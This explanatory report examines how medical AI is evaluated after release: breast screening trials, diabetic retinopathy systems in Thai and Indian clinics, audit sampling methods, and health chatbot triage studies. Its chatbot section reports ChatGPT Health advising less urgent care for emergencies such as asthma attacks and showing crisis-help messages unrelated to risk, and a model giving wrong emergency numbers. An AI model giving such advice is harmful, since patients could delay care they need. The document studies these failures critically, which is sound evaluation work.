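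To check an adjustment this large, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect. The difference in detection was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but a remaining bias of 10%, more than half of the reported benefit, is still possible. The German result is more believable because the Swedish trial, which did not have this problem, also found more cancers with AI.

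In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal. Clearing those scans without a radiologist reading them would have missed these cancers, about 77 per million women screened, but spared many healthy women a recall. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading. These figures leave out any cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

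In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made readers less alert. However, readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with these scans, and they may have moved doubtful scans to the other viewer. The counts are too small to show whether the tag had this effect, but a programme that removes one human reader should watch for it.

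### The results per million women

The table gives the differences between AI-supported and ordinary reading as cases per million women screened, with 95% confidence intervals. The Swedish figures are calculated from the trial's counts.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 1,400 more (500 to 2,300 more) | 1,000 more (300 to 1,700 more) |
| Invasive cancers detected | 1,000 more (200 to 1,800 more) | 400 more (200 fewer to 1,000 more) |
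| In situ cancers detected | 430 more (40 to 820 more) | 600 more (300 to 800 more) |
| Women recalled | 1,500 more (200 fewer to 3,200 more) | 1,000 fewer (2,600 fewer to 600 more) |
| Interval cancers | 210 fewer (700 fewer to 280 more) | Not yet counted in the 2025 paper |
| Readings by radiologists | 920,000 fewer | No fewer, since two still read each scan |

If each radiologist does 5,000 readings a year, 920,000 readings would occupy about 180 radiologists. The reduction in workload is the most certain of the Swedish results, because it follows almost directly from the rule for assigning readers. The effect on interval cancers is the least certain, and even its direction is unclear.

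The intervals also cover only chance variation. MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls about half as many women as Germany does. Results elsewhere could fall outside the intervals.

### Would the extra cancers have caused harm?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so a higher detection rate may mean both more lives saved and more needless treatment.

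The concern about overdiagnosis is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. They made up 23 of the 76 additional cancers in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues reply that AI found no more low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, while 12 of the additional cancers were high-grade. Most of the other additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 21 were of types with a poorer prognosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, an expert panel agrees that this pattern suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

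The high-grade tumours support that view, but small size and clear lymph nodes are weak evidence for it, because harmless cancers have these features as well as dangerous ones caught early. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

The interval cancers partly test whether the 76 additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. If all of them would have, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval the reduction would be about 37. The remaining cancers might have been found at the next screening round or later, or they might never have caused harm.

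The rise in sensitivity in MASAI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, does not resolve this. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so every overdiagnosed cancer raises it. The 76 additional detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even with no change in interval cancers.

The German results are more worrying. About 60% of the additional detections were in situ cancers, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues accept that overdiagnosis is possible, and say that two to three years of follow-up are needed to show whether finding these cancers leads to fewer interval cancers and fewer tumours at the next round. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, fewer of them should appear in later rounds, especially at an advanced stage.

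### Adoption and the evidence from 2026

Health services are adopting AI before results from later screening rounds are available. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, staff shortages drove much of the early adoption in Sweden and Denmark, and randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Combining these trials' results could show the effect on interval cancers more clearly than any single trial. Jessie Gommers, first author of MASAI's final paper, said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI, although it may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

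Another approach uses AI to decide who needs a different kind of scan. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers selected women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who also had an MRI. This approach could help find tumours that no reader can see on a mammogram, but it requires additional MRI scans.

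*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services in the UK. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are far below those in MASAI, partly because the UK study followed women for 39 months and counted many later cancers. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower than the first radiologist's, 94.3% against 95.2%, so it would flag about 9,000 more healthy women per million before any other radiologist looked at the scans.

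The researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the alert threshold. If a threshold meant to flag 6% of women flags 8%, radiologists have another 20,000 scans to review for every million women screened.

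## Eye screening in Thailand and India: checking a system after release

Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Researchers have tested it on stored images, in Thai clinics and, after its release, on a random sample of the patients it had screened in India. Missed cases are easier to find than in breast screening, where it takes years to learn which cancers were missed. Retinopathy usually shows in the photograph, which specialists can re-read at any time.

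Doctors grade retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A patient with at least moderate retinopathy or signs of macular oedema usually needs a specialist, so doctors call these conditions referable disease.

### The laboratory test

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 photographs that doctors had graded. They tested it on 9,963 images from US screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals, using the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer.

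The network gives each image a probability of disease, and its users choose how high that must be to flag the patient. Gulshan and colleagues reported two settings:

| Setting | US sensitivity | US specificity | French sensitivity | French specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Fewer misses | 97.5% | 93.4% | 96.1% | 93.9% |

About 8% of the readable US images showed referable disease. Among a million such images, the second setting would miss about 2,000 with disease instead of 7,600, but it would raise 61,000 false alarms instead of 18,000.

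These results leave out 1,158 US images, or 12%, that the ophthalmologists judged not fully gradable. When Gulshan and colleagues included those images and counted an unreadable image as a reason for referral, specificity at the more sensitive setting fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The share of patients referred unnecessarily therefore more than doubled, probably because the network rejected some images that the doctors could read.

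### Rejected images in Thai clinics

On 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, the system found 97% of referable cases and the programme's human graders found 74%, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. That comparison also used only gradable images.

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The health ministry aims to screen 60% of those patients each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed most of the images to a specialist in batches that could cover several weeks. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for an answer that the AI could, in principle, give in ten minutes.

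For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because they fell below the minimum quality its designers had set to keep it accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The type of camera also affects image quality. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which 12–43% of images were ungradable when the camera worked through an undilated pupil, compared with 3.4% when staff had used drops to widen it.

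Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The system had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

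Accuracy measures would not reveal these problems. Researchers usually leave images that the software rejects out of the calculation, so sensitivity can stay high even when a fifth of patients go home without a result.

The nurses also saw benefits. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients by herself, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Others told Beede and colleagues that they hoped to get better at reading the images themselves, or to use the AI's results to convince doctors who dismissed their assessments.

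### Accuracy in Thai clinics

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got their results immediately, and regional retina specialists re-read every image as a safety check. The researchers compared the system's readings and the regional specialists' readings with those of a separate panel of specialists. The results below are for vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema).

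| | AI system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0%) |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Of every 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system would miss 86 and the specialists 152. This is strong evidence that the software can read images from ordinary clinics about as well as specialists. But the study excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed and patients already diagnosed with severe disease. In routine use, specialists would also not re-read every image.

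The system referred 31.5% of patients because of eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand met its screening target and referred the same share, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or 4,250 for each of its 200 retina specialists. General ophthalmologists could see some of these patients, but referrals on this scale could still overwhelm the service that screening is meant to help. Yuan and Lee (2022) warn in their commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that patients may be unable to get specialist care after a referral. They add that the study did not prove that patients who get results on the spot are more likely to attend a follow-up appointment, which was one of the main hopes for the system.

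### The audit in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a hospital group in southern India, has used the system to screen more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first large audit of an eye-screening AI after release. Many of them worked for Google or Aravind.

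About once a quarter, the auditors randomly selected roughly 400 images from all those the system had processed for any of its users. The published results cover Aravind's share: 4,537 images, each from a different patient, at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. The selection did not depend on the system's results, so it included patients the system had cleared. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 certified in the United States, graded each image and tried to resolve any disagreement. The audit excluded images with unresolved disagreements or incomplete grades.

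| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Share of cases not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

The system graded four of the 146 severe cases as moderate, but a moderate grade also leads to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe retinopathy qualified for referral. This is a very good result, since about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, assuming it missed nobody. By the rule of three, finding no missed severe cases in 4,537 images is compatible with up to about 400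 missed cases among 600,000 people.

The result for macular oedema is less reassuring. The system did not refer 3.7% of the sight-threatening cases in the sample, or about 15 people, all with macular oedema. If such missed cases were as common among the 600,000 people as in the sample, the system would have failed to refer nearly 2,000 of them.

Leaving out images on which the graders disagreed may have made the system look better than it is. In the 2016 US test, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on 86% of the images without referable disease but on only 20% of those with it. Three graders who can discuss an image will agree more often than that, but the excluded images probably still contained a larger share of difficult cases than the rest. The graders also judged the same photographs as the system, so neither would detect disease outside the camera's field of view or swelling visible only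 on a more detailed scan.

### Unreadable images in India

The system could not grade 20.9% of the Indian images for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The system rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. A Wall Street Journal report from a hospital in India, cited by HealthExec, also found that images from field clinics were often too poor for the system to make a diagnosis.

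Some of the rejected images came from people with severe disease. Four undergraded cases out of 146 would give a sensitivity of 97.3%. The reported figure is 97.0%, so the calculation probably covered only about 133 cases, and the system had probably rejected the images of the other dozen or so. These patients still qualified for referral because the programme refers anyone with an unreadable image of either eye.

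That rule makes the programme safer but creates a lot of work. If the sampled image alone had decided each referral, the system would have referred at least 36% of patients, more than half of them because it could not read the image. Among 600,000 people, that would mean about 125,000 referrals for unreadable images. Brant and colleagues note that an institution could relax the quality threshold. That would reduce these referrals, but the system would also grade worse images and probably make more mistakes.

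### One average for 45 sites

The audit's main results combine all 45 sites, which differed in what happened after the system missed a case. At Aravind's main hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined every patient anyway. At its vision centres, technicians examined patients' eyes and an ophthalmologist reviewed the cases remotely. At diabetes clinics, patients had only a photograph and the AI's result, so a miss there was the most likely to go unnoticed.

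The sample was too small to measure sensitivity at each site, because about 100 images per site would include only three severe cases on average. A site where the system caught all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%. An audit can address this by grouping similar sites or taking more images from the sites where a miss would do the most harm.

A sudden decline is also hard to detect. The audit covered about 18 quarters and found an average of eight severe cases in each. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 80%, the auditors would have only about a 50% chance of seeing two or more undergraded cases in the next quarter's sample. They would detect such a fall sooner with larger quarterly samples.

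Sensitivity can fall even if the software and cameras stay the same. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* followed Thai patients through two rounds of screening. Brant and colleagues give the system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. Cases were harder to diagnose in the second round, probably because the first had already found many of the obvious ones. A programme that audits only its first round may therefore overestimate the system's later performance.

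### Why auditors must read cleared cases

Specialists see the people whom a screening system refers, so a hospital can easily learn how many of its alarms were false. It is tempting to use those patients as the audit, but they reveal almost nothing about misses. Suppose two systems each screen 10,000 people, of whom 400 have the disease:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 390 | 200 |
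| Healthy people flagged | 390 | 200 |
| Sick people cleared | 10 | 200 |
| Flagged people who are sick | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 50% |

A hospital that re-reads only flagged cases would find that half of each system's alarms were correct, but it could not tell that System B misses 20 times as many sick people. Statisticians call this verification bias.

Auditors therefore have to read a random sample of cleared cases and weight them by the sampling rate. Suppose they check everyone System B flags and 5% of the 9,600 people it clears. They would expect to find 200 sick people in the first group and ten in the second. Because the auditors read only one cleared case in 20, each of the ten represents 20 cleared people with the disease. The estimated number of misses is therefore 200, which gives the correct sensitivity of 200 out of 400, or 50%. Without the weighting, the sensitivity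 would appear to be 200 out of 210, or 95%.

Auditors may find no misses in a random sample of cleared cases even when many exist. If they read 4,000 cases and find none, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%, by the rule of three. Among 600,000 cleared people, that would be 450 misses. To lower this limit to 45, auditors would need to read 40,000 cleared cases without finding a miss.

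Auditors may also overlook some misses. If a single auditor were no better at spotting disease than Thailand's regional specialists, the upper bound would rise from 450 to about 530. Using several graders, as Brant and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Hiding the system's result from the graders also helps. A programme can look for further misses among people who develop serious disease soon after a negative result, much as breast screening programmes count interval cancers.

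### Reading more of the doubtful cases

Auditors can often learn more from the same number of readings if they concentrate on cases the system classified with low confidence. Google's 2016 network gave each image a probability of disease, so auditors could treat images cleared with a probability just below the threshold as low-confidence cases.

Suppose a system has cleared 600,000 people, 300 of whom have the disease. Its confidence was low for 60,000 of these people, including 270 of the 300 it missed. The other 540,000 include only 30 misses. The auditors can do only 4,000 readings. They could choose all 4,000 at random from the 600,000 people, or 2,000 at random from each group.

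| | 4,000 from all cleared cases | 2,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the auditors should expect to find | 2 | 9 |
| Chance of finding no misses | 14% | Less than 0.1% |
| Standard error of the estimated total | 210 | 130 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. The auditors would need about 11,000 readings to reduce it to 130 if they chose from all cleared cases. Finding nine misses instead of two also gives engineers more examples to help them work out what went wrong.

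The auditors must correct for having read a larger share of the doubtful cases. They do this by giving each miss a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of cases they read from it:

estimated misses = (low-confidence misses found × 60,000 / 2,000) + (other misses found × 540,000 / 2,000)

Each low-confidence miss therefore counts as 30, and each miss in the other group as 270. If the auditors find nine low-confidence misses and none in the other group, they estimate 270 misses. Without weights, they would scale nine misses in 4,000 readings up to 1,350 among 600,000 people, which is far too many.

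This approach works less well if the system is often confident when it is wrong. If the auditors find no misses among 2,000 confident verdicts, there could still be up to 810 among all 540,000. A sample from all cleared cases would include about 3,600 confident verdicts, and finding no misses among them would lower that limit to 450. The auditors should keep reading many confident verdicts, especially when a system is new and nobody knows how far to trust its confidence.

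### New clinics and cameras

Google has licensed the model to three partners, which aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. The audit found no missed severe cases in 4,537 images, but even if the new clinics were just like Aravind's, that result would be consistent with nearly 4,000 missed severe cases in 6 million screenings.

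Conditions in new clinics may be quite different from those in which a system was developed. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a product that another company had developed using images of dilated eyes. For the test, field workers went house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera. The product correctly classified only 63% of the eyes with referable disease.

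The partners will therefore need random samples from their own clinics and cameras, and new samples after each software update.

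## Health chatbots: from test questions to hundreds of millions of users

A chatbot takes any question in any words, and often no clinician sees the conversation, whereas an eye-screening system answers one question about one kind of photograph, which specialists can re-read later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, a figure based on the company's own analysis of conversations.

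OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask the chatbot to explain a test result or help prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But it also says it worked with physicians on how urgently the chatbot should encourage people to see a clinician, which is what someone with chest pain would want to know. The product opened to a small group of users first, so the 230 million figure refers to users of ChatGPT as a whole.

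### Thirty scenarios and 960 answers

Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, began testing the product's triage, its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 vignettes, or short written cases, two for each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other also included laboratory results, vital signs or examination findings.

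They then produced 16 variants of each vignette by varying four details: the patient's race (white or Black), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark offering false reassurance or alarm, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. The 60 vignettes yielded 960 answers. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to the ER now", and could not ask questions first.

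Three physicians had already decided the right urgency. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right answer | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
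| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline of Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) is based on the last row, which covers 64 answers about only two illnesses. The chatbot rated a worsening asthma attack as less urgent than it was in 28 of 32 answers, and did the same for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Its explanations for asthma often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, as if the danger would begin only when the patient lost that ability.

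After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, it underrated the urgency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. That is no better an estimate for emergencies in general than the 52% from the original two, because both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers picked; asthma alone would have given 88%.

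The test also shows less than the number of answers suggests. If the 128 correct answers were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 2.3%. But they cover only four emergencies, and even if the researchers had chosen those four at random, four successes would be compatible with failure on up to 53% of similar emergencies. One referee made this point about the whole study in the *Peer Review File* (2026), writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variants barely change its output.

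### Missing crisis messages

ChatGPT can display a message directing a user with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving such thoughts, each with and without test results and in 16 variants. The message appeared in 41 of 224 answers.

There was no medical logic to when the message appeared. In a scenario where the person had identified a method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained no test results and in none of the 16 when the prompt included them. In another, about a patient whose antidepressant had failed, it appeared in all 16 answers with test results but only seven without. It never appeared in four of the seven scenarios.

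The alert appeared in 17% of answers to people who had identified a method and 20% of answers to the others, so it was roughly unrelated to risk, which is a serious fault in a safeguard. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, went further than these counts support when he told Gizmodo that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". Answers without the alert did not necessarily give bad advice. In psychiatric cases with only one correct level of urgency, just 1 of 64 answers recommended care that was less urgent than it should have been.

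### Choosing a letter or answering freely

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that limit but argued that real use would probably be no safer, because real patients give less complete information than the vignettes did. This is plausible, but in a real conversation the chatbot can also ask for what is missing. Without testing, it is hard to know whether real use is safer or less safe than the study suggests.

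Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, partly repeated the study on five newer models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. In one experiment they gave each model the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. The table shows how often the model recommended emergency care:

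| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

So for three of the models, the letter format caused a failure that a patient would not have seen in an ordinary answer. The effect was much smaller across all 17 of the team's scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the messages were written like a patient's and the models could answer freely. Nearly a third of the free answers still recommended the wrong level of urgency.

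The replication also has weaknesses. Language models wrote the scenarios under a clinician's direction, and two of the five tested models graded the free-form answers, including their own. Each patient-style prompt was a single message, so these models could not get replies to follow-up questions either. The study gives good reason to distrust 52% as a general failure rate, but it does not show that chatbots triage safely.

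### The same symptoms, asked again

A consistent chatbot would give the same advice when two people describe the same illness differently, or when one person asks the same question twice. Researchers can test this by repeating a question word for word, rewording it, or changing details that should not affect the advice.

The asthma experiment measured how much a model's recommendations vary when exactly the same prompt is repeated. If a model recommends emergency care with probability q each time, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For GPT-5.2 in the letter format, q was 16%, so about 27% of pairs would disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models gave the same recommendation every time, which was wrong for Gemini but right for both Claude models.

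Changing the description of the patient had a larger effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the Mount Sinai team's original asthma prompts, which again required the models to answer with a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of these prompts, compared with 16% of runs on the replication's own description of an asthma attack. Claude Opus recommended it in 7 of the 16 variants, compared with 100% of runs on the replication's description. The two descriptions differed in more than phrasing, but both patients needed emergency care, so which model looked safer depended on the description used.

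Irrelevant details affected the advice mostly in borderline cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of answers when the vignette included a falsely reassuring or alarming remark and in 3.3% when it didn't. About half the shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no clear effect, but the test was too small to rule out a large one. In the cases where recommending too little urgency was most dangerous, the odds of that error for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to 7.5 times the odds for white patients.

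The Mount Sinai team ran each variant only once, so a single changed answer is hard to interpret. Suppose the chatbot rates a case too low when the patient is a woman and correctly when the patient is a man. The patient's sex may have changed the answer, or the chatbot might have given both answers to either patient if asked repeatedly. Testers can tell these explanations apart by running every variant many times and checking whether answers differ more between variants than between runs of the same variant.

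### What gets lost between the chatbot and its user

Even if a chatbot's answers are perfectly repeatable, its usefulness depends on what people tell it and what they take from its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised experiment, led from Oxford, that tested this. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose among five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

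Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where correct answers disappeared:

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
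|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the first loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message included only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. One person asking about gallstone pain never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the range of answers.

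The models made mistakes as well. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In another, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of possible bleeding around the brain, but the symptoms both described were already alarming.

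The larger loss came after the model had replied. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. A doctor would normally say which possibility is most worrying and check that the patient has understood.

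The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly on the more important question of what to do next, and only 43% of all responses were right.

Participants were imagining their symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms better or pay closer attention to the reply. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues doubt that higher scores on medical tests will automatically help real users. In their study, models often scored above 80% on exam questions related to scenarios where fewer than 20% of participants answered correctly.

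Simulated patients were no substitute for people either. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it did well on different scenarios than people did. OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a set of test conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. Bean and colleagues did not test HealthBench, but their results are a reason to run trials with real users as well.

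### Small percentages of 800 million people

Some conversations are dangerous because of the state the user is in. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, which gives these totals:

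| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure users' distress, not whether ChatGPT caused it or responded badly to it. Some people appear in more than one row, and many may appear week after week, so adding the rows or multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would count the same people repeatedly.

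These users are rare enough that ordinary testing can miss them. A random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations it selects for their difficulty.

### Counting a rare category

Nobody can read the conversations of 800 million people, so a company needs software to classify them. As in screening for a rare disease, false alarms can then outnumber the true cases. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

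| | Show the signs | Do not show the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 560,000 | 799.4 million |
| Flagged | 504,000 | 799,000 |

Only 39% of the flagged users belong in the category, and counting flags would give a total of 1.3 million people, more than twice the true number. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show these signs. At that rate, only about 8% of flags on single messages would be right.

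An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the classifier flags 0.163% of users. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 recovers the true 0.07%. But the correction relies on knowing the false-positive rate very precisely:

| False-positive rate used in the correction | Estimated people per week |
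|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.10% | 560,000 |
| 0.15% | 115,000 |

To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, experts would have to review about 15,000 users known not to be in the category. Even then, the estimate could lie anywhere between the top and bottom rows. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 points would take about 380,000 users.

OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot make this correction or tell whether OpenAI already has. The company warned that the figures "may change materially" as its methods improve, and acknowledged that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. A later rise in the published share could reflect more distress, a different mix of users or a more sensitive classifier.

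### Why test failure rates should not be multiplied by users

Counting bad responses also requires a judgement about each conversation, and experts often disagree. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, a 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not publish the rate before or after the update, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

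On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, an automated grader found that OpenAI's new model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the old one. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The improvement was also smaller in real use, where failures fell by an estimated 65%, compared with 89% on the test.

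The same caution applies to the 52% from the Mount Sinai study. Applying it to the 230 million people who ask health questions would treat each of them as having an emergency, when most may be asking about diet, minor illness or a test result. An estimate of the people harmed each week by advice that was not urgent enough would need several other quantities:

people harmed = people asking × share with an emergency × share of those whom the chatbot advises to wait × share who follow the advice × share harmed by the delay

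OpenAI has published only the first of these. The Mount Sinai study offers some evidence on the third, but it covers six emergencies in an artificial format, and the mix of emergencies among real users may be very different. The fourth could be low, because participants in the Oxford study often ignored the models' suggestions, and some people having an emergency will call an ambulance whatever a chatbot recommends. With so many factors unknown, their product could be a few people or many thousands.

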